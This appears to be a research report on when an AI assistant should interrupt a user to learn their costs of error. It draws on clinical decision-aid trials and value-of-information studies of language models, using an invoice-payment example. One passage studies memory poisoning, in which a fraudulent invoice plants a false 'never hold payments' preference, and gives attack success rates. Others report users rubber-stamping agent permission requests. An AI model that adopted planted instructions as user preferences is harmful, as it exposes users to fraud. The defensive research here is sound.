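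Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate way of asking in a trial, *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*. They recruited 282 Dutch people who had had a cancer other than lung cancer, and asked them to imagine having early lung cancer and to choose between surgery and precisely aimed radiotherapy. One group only read about the options, and another also ranked six features of the treatments by importance. The third did adaptive conjoint analysis, in which a program showed them 12 pairs of imaginary treatments and used their earlier answers to pick pairs that would be hard to choose between. It then showed them which features mattered most to them, but not which treatment those features favoured.

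The 12 comparisons did not make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. Clarity scores were already above 80 out of 100 in every group, which left little room for improvement. But the odds that a person's preferred treatment matched their most important feature were about 2.4 times as high with the comparisons as with information alone, and 1.9 times as high as with ranking. Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned this analysis. They also identified the most important feature from the comparisons in one group and from a ranking in the others, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

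If the result is right, people can choose more consistently without feeling that they do, so a developer who judged an assistant's questions only by asking Ana whether they helped could reject a useful question.

Newer, broader evidence is less favourable. Van Til and colleagues found 50 studies of exercises that measure preferences in numbers, but only nine were randomised trials. They describe the evidence on effectiveness as limited and mixed, and no method has proved best. Developers who borrow a method from medicine can therefore choose a simple one without giving up a proven advantage.

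### Time and effort

Stacey and colleagues found that using a decision aid during a consultation lengthened it by an average of 1.5 minutes (0.8 to 2.2). When patients used the aid beforehand, consultations were 3 minutes shorter on average. But this second estimate comes from only 420 people, and the true effect could be anything from 8 minutes shorter to 2 minutes longer.

These figures include the clinician's time but not the patient's time at home. The Australian trial measured how long men spent reading, and the comparison is useful because the two aids covered the same decision.

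| | Ten-page aid | Two-page aid |
|---|---|---|
| Made an informed choice | 38% | 33% |
| Picked the best description of overdiagnosis | 34% | 24% |
| Read it in under five minutes | 33% | 59% |
| Read most or all of it | 77% | 80% |
| Found it too long | 39% | 25% |
| Intended to have the test | 53% | 59% |

The longer aid's eight extra pages helped a few more men make an informed choice, mostly by explaining the harder ideas. When Pickles and colleagues scored knowledge of the main concepts only, without the numbers, the gap between the aids narrowed (46% against 43%) and could be due to chance. They recommend handing out the short aid and putting the long one online for those who want more.

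Syrowatka and colleagues compared results across 26 trials of computer-based decision aids. Aids that let readers control what they saw, for instance by opening optional detail, improved knowledge more than aids that did not. Tailored aids, which selected information to suit the patient, did worse than other aids on both knowledge and decisional conflict. These comparisons are between different trials, so something else about the tailored aids may explain their worse results. The results are still a reason to test whether personalised questions help.

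Some of the effort is mental. In the Dutch trial, people who considered themselves good with numbers felt more conflicted and more burdened after the 12 comparisons than similar people who had only read the information. Among people who considered themselves poor with numbers, those who did the comparisons felt less conflicted and less burdened. Questions about values can also upset people. In a trial described by Witteman and colleagues, 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer had better conversations about their future care after discussing their values, but were also more distressed.

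Asking questions in advance can save a professional's time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with 2,069 patients, some of whom answered a language model's questions before seeing a specialist. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes without the model. The model asked about symptoms and medical history, not values. When an assistant pays Ana's invoices, there is no consultation to shorten, so answering its questions takes her time without saving a professional's.

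### People who would rather not decide

Decision aids lowered the share of people who left the decision to their clinician by 28%, but many still did so. Some may prefer this, while others may never have had a real choice. *Research progress and implications of the application of large language model*, a review of shared decision-making in China, attributes most patients' passive acceptance of advice partly to traditional ways of talking to doctors. Older people in Chinese culture commonly leave decisions about end-of-life care to their adult children, so Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) plan to test a chatbot with the families of nursing home residents in Hong Kong (*Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*).

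Some people remain undecided even after they are informed. After reading the Australian decision aids, 31% of the men who saw the long version and 28% of those who saw the brief one were unsure whether to have the test. Some computer-based aids account for how involved the patient wants to be in the decision. An AI assistant could likewise accept "use your own judgement" as an answer, but it would then need a default.

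An AI might try to predict what the person would have chosen. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of a person's choices between treatments and predicted the others correctly about 70% of the time, roughly as well as human surrogates. Its accuracy was only 53% when it was given five choices and 64% with ten, so someone who delegated this way would still have to answer several questions first.

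Clinicians do not always offer a choice. The review of shared decision-making in China cites evidence that more than 31.6% of healthcare providers do not yet practise it. German law supports patients' autonomy, but *AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* reports that practice falls considerably short of the legal requirements, with lack of time a major obstacle. About a quarter of the Australian men who had already had a PSA test said that their doctor had simply done it. Software has time to ask every user, so its designers are more likely to make it ask too much than too little.

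### Judging success by stated values

Researchers usually judge values clarification by whether people's choices match the values they state, which can be circular. Suppose a program tells a man that his answers favour surgery, he chooses surgery, and the researchers record a match. He may have understood his values better, or he may just have followed the program's advice. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that decision analysis may do well partly because it closely resembles the test used to judge it.

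The scoring rules add to the difficulty. Pickles and colleagues counted men who were unsure as not intending to have the test, so a well-informed but undecided man with a slightly negative attitude counted as having made an informed choice to decline.

If people form their preferences while answering, as Slovic's review suggests, the questions may also have produced the values that the choice is then compared with. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, found that a language model's advice was no less effective than clinicians' advice at influencing the resuscitation preferences of patients with advanced cancer. The model gave advice and did not ask questions, but an assistant that does both could easily shape the answers it collects.

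A later measure, such as regret, would be more independent, but researchers may have to wait for it. The Cochrane trials measured regret weeks to months after the decision, and in one trial that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, the exercise reduced regret only after a year. Users often discover an assistant's errors sooner. Ana will probably know within weeks whether a held payment was genuine, and she can then say whether she would make the same choice again.

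### From the clinic to an AI assistant

Few researchers have yet used language models to find out what patients value. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of their use in health communication, included only five studies on shared decision-making.

*PreCare* (2025), the study closest to the kind of asking discussed here, tested a tool for advance care planning, in which people decide what care they would want if they became too ill to say. The 12 participants wrote an average of 358 words with AI assistants that asked about their values, compared with 88 with a fixed questionnaire, and 11 of them preferred the version with the assistants. People will evidently tell an AI a good deal about what matters to them, but writing four times as much is a burden, and the study did not test whether the extra words led to better choices.

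*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a randomised pilot on testing for hereditary cancer. Decisional conflict averaged 33 out of 100 with the chatbot and 53 without it, and regret averaged 18 with it and 37 without it. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and because the chatbot mainly taught people about genetic testing, the result is little evidence about the effect of asking patients what they value.

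*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests whether models use what patients tell them. The researchers added a sentence about the patient's values to medical cases and asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for a recommendation. The models always acknowledged the patient's values but changed their recommendations only modestly. Ana therefore can't tell from an acknowledgement whether her assistant is using her answer.

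The findings about length and about showing people what their answers imply are the most likely to carry over to an assistant. In both the Australian and the Dutch trials, people used the material alone and online, much as they would use an assistant, though their decisions were hypothetical. An assistant could apply both findings by asking Ana one short question, telling her what it would do based on her answer, and offering the details only if she wants them.

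The benefits of whole decision aids depend more on a clinician, because most patients discuss what they have read with one before acting on it. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* suggests that this conversation can matter a lot. Patients' decisional conflict fell from 57 to 10 with counselling alone, and from 43 to 9 with counselling and a decision aid. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the aid added no benefit for patients and a small one for their caregivers. Everyone received counselling, so the study can't show how well the aid would have worked without it.

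A clinician can also notice when a patient has misunderstood a question or is becoming distressed. People who talk to a language model may not get that help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people who consulted language models identified the relevant medical conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. The researchers attribute this to how people and models interacted. Neither standard tests nor simulated patients had predicted the result.

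## When is asking worth the interruption?

A patient usually spends a few minutes on a decision aid, once, for a choice that may affect years of their life, but an assistant that pays invoices could have a reason to question Ana every week. Whether a question is worth interrupting her for depends on what the assistant would do without the answer.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a new user receives an invoice with changed bank details, and the probability of fraud is again 0.2. The assistant doesn't know this user's costs of error, but assigns a probability of 0.3 that they match Ana's and 0.7 that they match Ben's. As before, the expected cost of holding is 80 for Ana and 2,400 for Ben, and the expected cost of paying is 400 for Ana and 100 for Ben.

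Without asking, the assistant has to choose one action for both kinds of user. If it asks first, it can hold for a user like Ana and pay for a user like Ben. The expected costs are:

- hold without asking: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 2,400 = 1,704
- pay without asking: 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 100 = 190
- ask first: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94

The best it can do without asking is to pay, at 190. The question is therefore worth 190 − 94, or 96, before subtracting its burden. In general,

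value of the question = min(E[hold], E[pay]) − E[min(hold, pay)]

where E is the average over the users the assistant might be dealing with. The first term picks the one action that is best on average, and the second picks the best action for each user.

A shorter calculation gives the same figure. The answer changes the action only if the user is like Ana, which has a probability of 0.3 and saves 320, and 0.3 × 320 is 96. Seven times out of ten, the user is like Ben, and the assistant pays as it would have without asking. Those users have to answer a question that doesn't benefit them.

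The value of the same question changes greatly with the risk of fraud.

| Probability of fraud | Best action without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Pay | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Pay | 47.5 | 46 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | Pay | 95 | 62 | 33 |
| 0.20 | Pay | 190 | 94 | 96 |
| 0.50 | Pay | 475 | 190 | 285 |
| 0.69 | Pay | 656 | 251 | 405 |
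| 0.80 | Hold | 426 | 286 | 140 |
| 0.95 | Hold | 106.5 | 106.5 | 0 |

At 0.02 the assistant should pay for both kinds of user, and at 0.95 it should hold for both, so the user's answer can't change the decision. Asking is most valuable near 0.69, where holding and paying are about equally good on average but each is clearly wrong for one kind of user.

The assistant should therefore ask only if the users it might plausibly be serving would need different actions and the expected saving from asking exceeds the burden of answering. If answering takes half a minute and the user's time is worth 60 an hour, the burden is 0.50, and at a fraud probability of 0.2 the question is easily worth asking. If the costs were a thousand times smaller, the question would be worth less than 0.10, and the assistant should pay without asking.

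The assistant could also tell the user the risk and ask, "Should I hold this payment?" If the user understands the risk and chooses well, that question is worth the same 96. But the answer applies only to this invoice, whereas an answer about the user's costs of error might also help with later ones.

### Act, ask or do nothing

The idea of valuing information by how much it improves decisions comes from decision analysis. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

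*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to office software. Horvitz's program, LookOut, worked with Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

Horvitz first derives an action threshold from the values of the possible outcomes, then adds asking as a third option. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less convenient than a wanted action taken without asking. As with deferring a diagnosis, the third option creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

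The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed service may be worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it.

LookOut came with default values for the outcomes, but users could give the software their own costs of error in advance by entering new values or setting the two thresholds directly. When LookOut asked a question, it asked whether the user wanted an appointment. Users know this, so their answer removes the uncertainty. But Ana doesn't know whether her invoice is genuine, so the assistant still has to act under uncertainty after she states her costs.

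### Language models that price their questions

Dong and colleagues adapted value of information to language models. At each turn, the model suggests a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes and no, and values each question much as the program by Chajewska and colleagues did. Unlike in that program, the language model itself estimates the probabilities, predicts the possible answers and revises its estimates for each answer. The method then subtracts a fixed penalty per question and asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

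Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on four tasks. In the first, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third, it used five earlier choices to predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt".

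Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and several thresholds. By their count, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any such tuning.

GPT-4.1 played both guessing games with 0.01 deducted from the score for each question. Scores are for ten animal games and one diagnosis, after deductions. The method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, but a fixed allowance of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored 14.40. When the deduction is this small, there is little to gain from choosing carefully when to stop asking. With a deduction of 0.05 per question, the method scored 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed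 allowance.

Two games show why the stakes matter. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, because the expected benefit of another question did not outweigh the burden of asking it. A rule that required 90% confidence continued to question 17 and reached the same correct answer. In the diagnosis game, that rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the method kept asking because a mistake would do serious harm.

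Dong and colleagues also varied the price for Gemini, again on the guessing games.

| Price per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best policy was never to ask, and the method did worse than that policy. With accurate estimates, it would have asked only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty, so it should have done at least as well as never asking. Gemini therefore seems to have overestimated how much its questions would help. This error matters most when the penalty is high, which is also when users most need the assistant to be selective.

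*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026) describes a similar method called REVOIR, which also accounts for the fact that the user may object after the assistant acts, and the assistant can then try again. The assistant asks only if the value of asking, minus the user's effort to read and answer, is higher than the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected.

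In one test, AI assistants planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked satisfied about 6 percentage points fewer than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52%, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but asked roughly one-eleventh as many questions.

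In the other test, the assistant answered ambiguous factual questions. The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that asked whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and a related one were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The payment example shows how this can happen. Learning whether a user is like Ana or Ben removes the same amount of uncertainty at every fraud probability, but it is worth 96 at 0.2 and nothing at 0.02 or 0.95.

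When simulated users could correct the assistant, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods needed more in total. For payments, this result favours actions the user can undo. If the assistant holds Ben's payment and tells him at once, he can release it before his supplier stops the delivery, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

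### When the costs are what the assistant does not know

Both methods assume the stakes are already known. Dong and colleagues set the rewards at 1 and 10. REVOIR's users can set what a question or a wrong action costs them, but the assistant is given these costs from the start and asks only what the user wants. The cooking test also counts every preference equally, so giving ordinary milk to someone with an allergy lowers the score only as much as serving the drinks late.

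The formula allows for unknown stakes. The assistant can assign probabilities to different costs of error just as it does to different animals or diseases, as in the example of Ana and Ben. But this creates difficulties that don't arise when it asks about intent.

One is that the assistant needs the absolute size of the costs. A person's cost ratio is enough to choose an action for them, but not to choose one action for several possible people. Suppose the assistant counts a wrongly held payment as 1 for everyone, so that a fraud costs Ana 20 and Ben one sixth. At a fraud probability of 0.2, holding has an expected cost of 0.8, and paying has an expected cost of

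0.2 × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1/6) = 1.22

Holding now looks better, although its expected cost in money is 1,704, compared with 190 for paying. The ratios don't show that a held payment costs Ben 30 times as much as it costs Ana. An assistant that learns only ratios from past users could therefore choose the wrong default for new ones, and it could not tell whether a question is worth half a minute. The size of the invoice is some guide to what a fraud would cost, but little guide to what a delay would cost.

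Unknown stakes also affect how much the assistant should spend on checking the facts. Suppose calling the supplier would settle whether the invoice is genuine but would cost 120 in staff time. If the assistant doesn't know the user's costs, the call is worth 190, because it would remove the whole expected cost of paying, so the assistant should call. Asking the user about their costs instead brings the total expected cost to 99, including a burden of 5 for the question. The call would then be worth only 80 for a user like Ana or 100 for one like Ben, so the assistant should not make it. If the call cost only 10, the assistant should call first and not ask about costs.

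The assistant's estimate of the stakes is also harder to check. A traveller's choice of flight confirms or refutes the model's prediction, and the supplier can confirm new bank details. But finding out that Ana's invoice is genuine doesn't show whether a fraud would have been 20 times as bad for her as the delay.

### Wrong priors, wrong prices and wrong answers

To apply the rule, the assistant needs a prior, which is how likely it thinks different costs are before it asks the user. The cancer screening surveys can't provide one for payments. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probabilities itself, and its estimates were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. For costs of error, there may be no record of correct answers to calibrate against.

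The table shows what happens when the assistant assumes the wrong share of users like Ana. The true share is 30%, the fraud probability is 0.2, and a question has a burden of 5.

| Assumed share like Ana | Calculated value of asking | What the assistant does | Actual average cost, including burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Pays without asking | 190 |
| 1% | 3.2 | Pays without asking | 190 |
| 30% | 96 | Asks | 99 |
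| 90% | 230 | Asks | 99 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 | Holds without asking | 1,704 |

An assistant that assumes 90% is badly wrong but does no harm, because it asks and the answer corrects it. A wrong prior does damage when it is also nearly certain. An assistant that is nearly sure everyone shares its default loss will calculate that every question about costs is worthless, so it will never ask one that could reveal its mistake.

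A wrong prior can also make the assistant ask too many questions. If only 1% of users were like Ana but the assistant assumed 30%, it would ask a question worth 3.2 at a burden of 5. The loss is 1.8 per invoice, far less than the 91 lost by failing to ask in the second row of the table. For a single invoice, overestimating how much users differ is therefore safer than underestimating it.

That advice has limits, because small losses add up. Suppose the assistant estimates the burden of a question at 1 when it is really 5. It will then ask about invoices with a 5% risk of fraud, where the answer is worth 1.5, and lose 3.5 each time, or 700 over 200 invoices. If it estimates the burden at 100 instead, it won't ask even when the risk is 20%, and will lose 91 on each of those invoices.

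Nobody has a good way to set the penalty for interrupting a user. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although they warn that frequent questions can frustrate users and erode their trust. They call the accurate modelling of mental effort a major open problem. In its test on factual questions, REVOIR penalizes messages by length. There is no penalty up to a word limit, and it then rises until, at twice that limit, it cancels out the value of a perfect answer. Neither penalty depends on whether the user is in a meeting. People also differ in how much they mind being interrupted, and asking them about it would be another interruption.

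Asking also causes a delay while the assistant waits for a reply. Suppose users reply before the payment is due only half the time. If the assistant pays when it hears nothing, asking is still worth 48. If it holds the payment until the user replies, the average cost rises to 899, compared with 190 if it never asks. An assistant should therefore decide before it asks what it will do if nobody answers.

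The calculation above assumes that people answer correctly. Suppose the assistant asks whether one fraud would be worse than four wrongly held payments, and one in ten users of each kind gives the wrong answer. Among all users, 27% are like Ana and say yes, and 7% are like Ben and say yes by mistake. Holding after every yes would save 0.27 × 320, or 86, but lose 0.07 × 2,300, or 161. The assistant should therefore make the payment whether the user says yes or no, which makes asking pointless. Asking is useful only if fewer than about 5.6% of users of each kind answer wrongly.

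A second question can restore the value. Asking everyone who says yes to confirm, and holding only after a second yes, saves about 62 on average before subtracting the burden. This assumes that the second answer is as reliable as the first and that the mistakes are independent. In practice, someone who misunderstood the first question may well misunderstand the second, so the second should describe the consequences in different words. But a program that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question, because it has no value by itself. Boutilier identified this weakness in 2002, and the REVOIR paper acknowledges that its method has it too.

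### What laboratories tell their models

Companies that train language models also publish guidance on when a model should check with the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in the details themselves while controlling their side effects in the real world.

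OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer, which in this report's terms is guidance on forming a prior.

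In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new and old versions. By his account, a model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. Controlling side effects is now a principle that users can explicitly override, though this may change little in practice.

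A model could follow this guidance and still fail to ask about costs of error. If Ana tells it to pay invoices unless the risk is too high, it has no obvious reason to check with her, because her intent is clear and she would endorse the instruction on reflection. But her answer about the costs of error could be worth far more than the half minute it takes.

The Spec also conflicts to some extent with a strict calculation of value. Mowshowitz quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Under another passage, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that asks only when the answer is worth more than the burden of asking will otherwise rely on such predictions. This is harmless at a fraud probability of 0.02, because Ana and Ben would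 both want it to pay. At 0.05, with a burden of 5, the assistant pays without asking, although holding the payment would be slightly better for a user like Ana. It could respect both concerns by telling her afterwards what it assumed.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which he says emphasises character and virtue. With either kind of guidance, the model still has to recognise when a question is worthwhile. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

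Experiments suggest that models judge this poorly on their own. When Dong and colleagues let GPT-4.1 decide when to stop asking, it asked an average of 17.8 questions to identify an animal but only 6.3 to diagnose a patient, although a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much. Some of the difference is reasonable, since there were 100 animals and only 15 diseases. But with the value calculation, the model asked 11.8 and 8.1 questions and was right more often in both games. Its share of correct diagnoses rose from 53% to 78%.

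More reasoning does not seem to help models decide when to ask. In tests of REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when it reasoned above low effort and decided for itself whether to ask. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether they needed more information from the user.

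## How can an assistant learn someone's costs with fewer questions?

Frequent questions take up people's time and get worse answers. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software and ask the user's permission before risky steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people read the requests, the company paid 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

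Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. But working programmers describe the same habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 33.6% of surveyed software practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default. In 80 of the 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had let the agent act without asking permission, often to escape hundreds of requests per session.

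If an assistant asked Ana about every doubtful invoice, she would probably treat its questions the same way. In the payment example, a question about costs becomes useless if more than about 5.6% of users answer it wrongly, which even slight inattention could cause. If the assistant treated fifty quick approvals as evidence of what she wants, it would wrongly conclude that she hardly minds fraud. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

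Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also think harder about a question that affects many actions. A question about costs can also affect many actions if the assistant reuses the answer.

### Guessing from other people

The assistant could avoid asking by assuming that a user is like most other users. *When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, models how many questions this saves and which users bear the errors. Each user has a number of yes-or-no preferences, such as which places to visit on a holiday. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and on each item there is a small probability that a user differs from their group. The assistant knows how common each group is but not which one the user belongs to. It can ask about some items and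 guess the rest. The user's score is the number of items, minus one for each question and one for each wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten items, 90% of users belong to the larger group, and people depart from their group's taste 5% of the time. The assistant can guess the user's taste on every item from the larger group's, or ask about one item and assume the user belongs to whichever group the answer fits.

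| | Average score | Score in the larger group | Score in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess everything | 8.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask one question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

An assistant that maximizes the average score should not ask, even though almost all its guesses are wrong for one user in ten. With 30 items, the same question would raise the average score from 25.8 to 26.2, because the answer would improve 29 guesses instead of nine.

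Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to identify each person's top two, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the best average score but favoured people with common tastes. As the researchers gave more weight to the people with the worst results, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. But asking more is not always fairer, because in the theoretical model an assistant judged only on its very worst results should ask nothing. Some people will disagree with all its remaining guesses however many questions it asks.

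The model counts every wrong guess as equally bad, but with payments, the minority can lose much more than the majority gains. If only 1% of users were like Ana, a question with a burden of 5 would not be worth asking on average, and each of those users would have an expected cost of 400 instead of 80. The assistant would also need a prior for how common each group is, and nobody seems to have one for payments.

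### Rules and remembered answers

An assistant can ask fewer questions by remembering a user's answer and using it in later decisions. At a fraud risk of 5%, learning whether a new user was like Ana or Ben was worth only 1.5 for one invoice, less than the burden of 5 for asking. If the answer also applies to four later invoices with the same risk, it is worth 7.5 in total, so the assistant should ask.

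People can also set rules in advance, but those rules may leave much undecided. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. People in another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

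The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but five of the seven requests they avoided were for actions that no rule covered and that ran automatically. Once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules, they did not reliably save time. The rules group also blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time. Participants in the rules group were asked about most of the actions that went through, and approved them. The comparison is not fully random because Yan assigned some participants directly to the rules group to even out the numbers.

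A stored cost ratio could let the assistant decide more cases without asking than these rules do. Under "Ask before spending money", the assistant asks Ana about an invoice whether its fraud risk is 1% or 50%. With a ratio of 20, it would pay the first and hold the second. But the ratio has to be right for the invoice in question, and her costs may differ between suppliers or change over the year.

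Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, designed a memory for preferences that change. It keeps stable preferences, preferences that belong to one project or setting, and passing goals in separate layers, and lowers its confidence in each at a different rate. At the basic rates, which a trained component adjusts, a week without confirmation leaves 93% of the confidence in a stable preference, 50% in one tied to a setting and 3% in a passing goal. When something contradicts a stored preference, the system can:

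- keep the old preference
- add a new one
- limit the old one to a particular setting
- replace it
- set the new claim aside until something confirms it
- ask the user

An assistant learning someone's costs of error needs to be able to limit a preference to particular cases. If Ana writes "just pay this one, they're threatening to stop work", she is probably talking about a single supplier. If the assistant lowered her general ratio in response, it would stop protecting her from fraud elsewhere.

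The contradiction may also come from someone other than Ana. A fraudulent invoice could include the line "the client has asked that our payments never be held", and an assistant that reads invoices might save this as her preference. In simulated conversations, Hossain and colleagues compared their system with a filter that accepts only information from the user's own messages.

| | CAPTURE | Filter by source |
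|---|---|---|
| Genuine changes followed | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| Planted claims that succeeded | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Planted claims that succeeded when the user had pasted them in | 17.5% | 43.6% |
| Planted claims that succeeded when the attacker adapted to the defence | 24.7% | 22.1% |

The filter was weakest when users pasted text from elsewhere, which Ana might easily do with a supplier's email. The new system's advantage against planted claims disappeared when attackers could study it. So it would be unwise to let a remembered statement alone raise Ana's threshold for holding payments. The assistant could ask her to confirm any change that would expose her to the worse error, and accept changes in the safer direction without asking.

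Hossain and colleagues also prove a condition for when asking beats guessing. Let e be the probability that the assistant's best guess about a contradiction is wrong, κ the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, and ε the probability that the user's answer is wrong. The assistant should ask when

e > κ + ε

If asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a wrong decision, and one answer in twenty is wrong, the assistant should ask whenever its best guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. The proof makes the usual assumption that both possible mistakes are equally bad. But for Ana, believing a planted claim could lead to fraud, while ignoring a genuine change might only delay a payment, so even a small chance that the claim is planted could justify a question.

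The working system uses a simpler rule. It asks when its probabilities for the six options are too evenly spread, and the researchers set the cut-off to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. In the test, 79% of its questions came at moments labelled as suitable for asking, and it failed to ask at 30% of such moments. The cap on questions limits the burden on the user, but the stakes don't affect when the system asks, so it could ask Ana how long she likes her emails and then guess about her payments.

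### When in a task to ask

An answer can arrive too late to be useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose value in long tasks. It used 84 task descriptions that each lacked necessary information, and supplied that information after the agent had completed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected steps. The agents could not ask for it, so the results measure how useful the information was, not how well the agents asked. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

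| Missing information | Complete instructions | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tasks with online tools) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input data (tasks with online tools) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal (software repairs) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Constraint (software repairs) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

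In the tasks with online tools, an agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one with complete instructions, but learning it after 70% of the steps no longer helped. In the software repairs, even an answer after 90% of the steps raised the success rate, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, the agents failed so often that timing had no clear effect.

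A cost ratio most resembles what Gulati and colleagues call a constraint, a missing rule or threshold. In the code repairs, that kind of information lost value slowly, probably because an agent can rewrite code. An assistant can't take back a payment, so if it is working through 40 invoices, Ana's answer is most useful before the first doubtful payment and no use for payments it has already made. It could pay the clearly genuine invoices first, leave the doubtful ones until last and ask her once about all of them.

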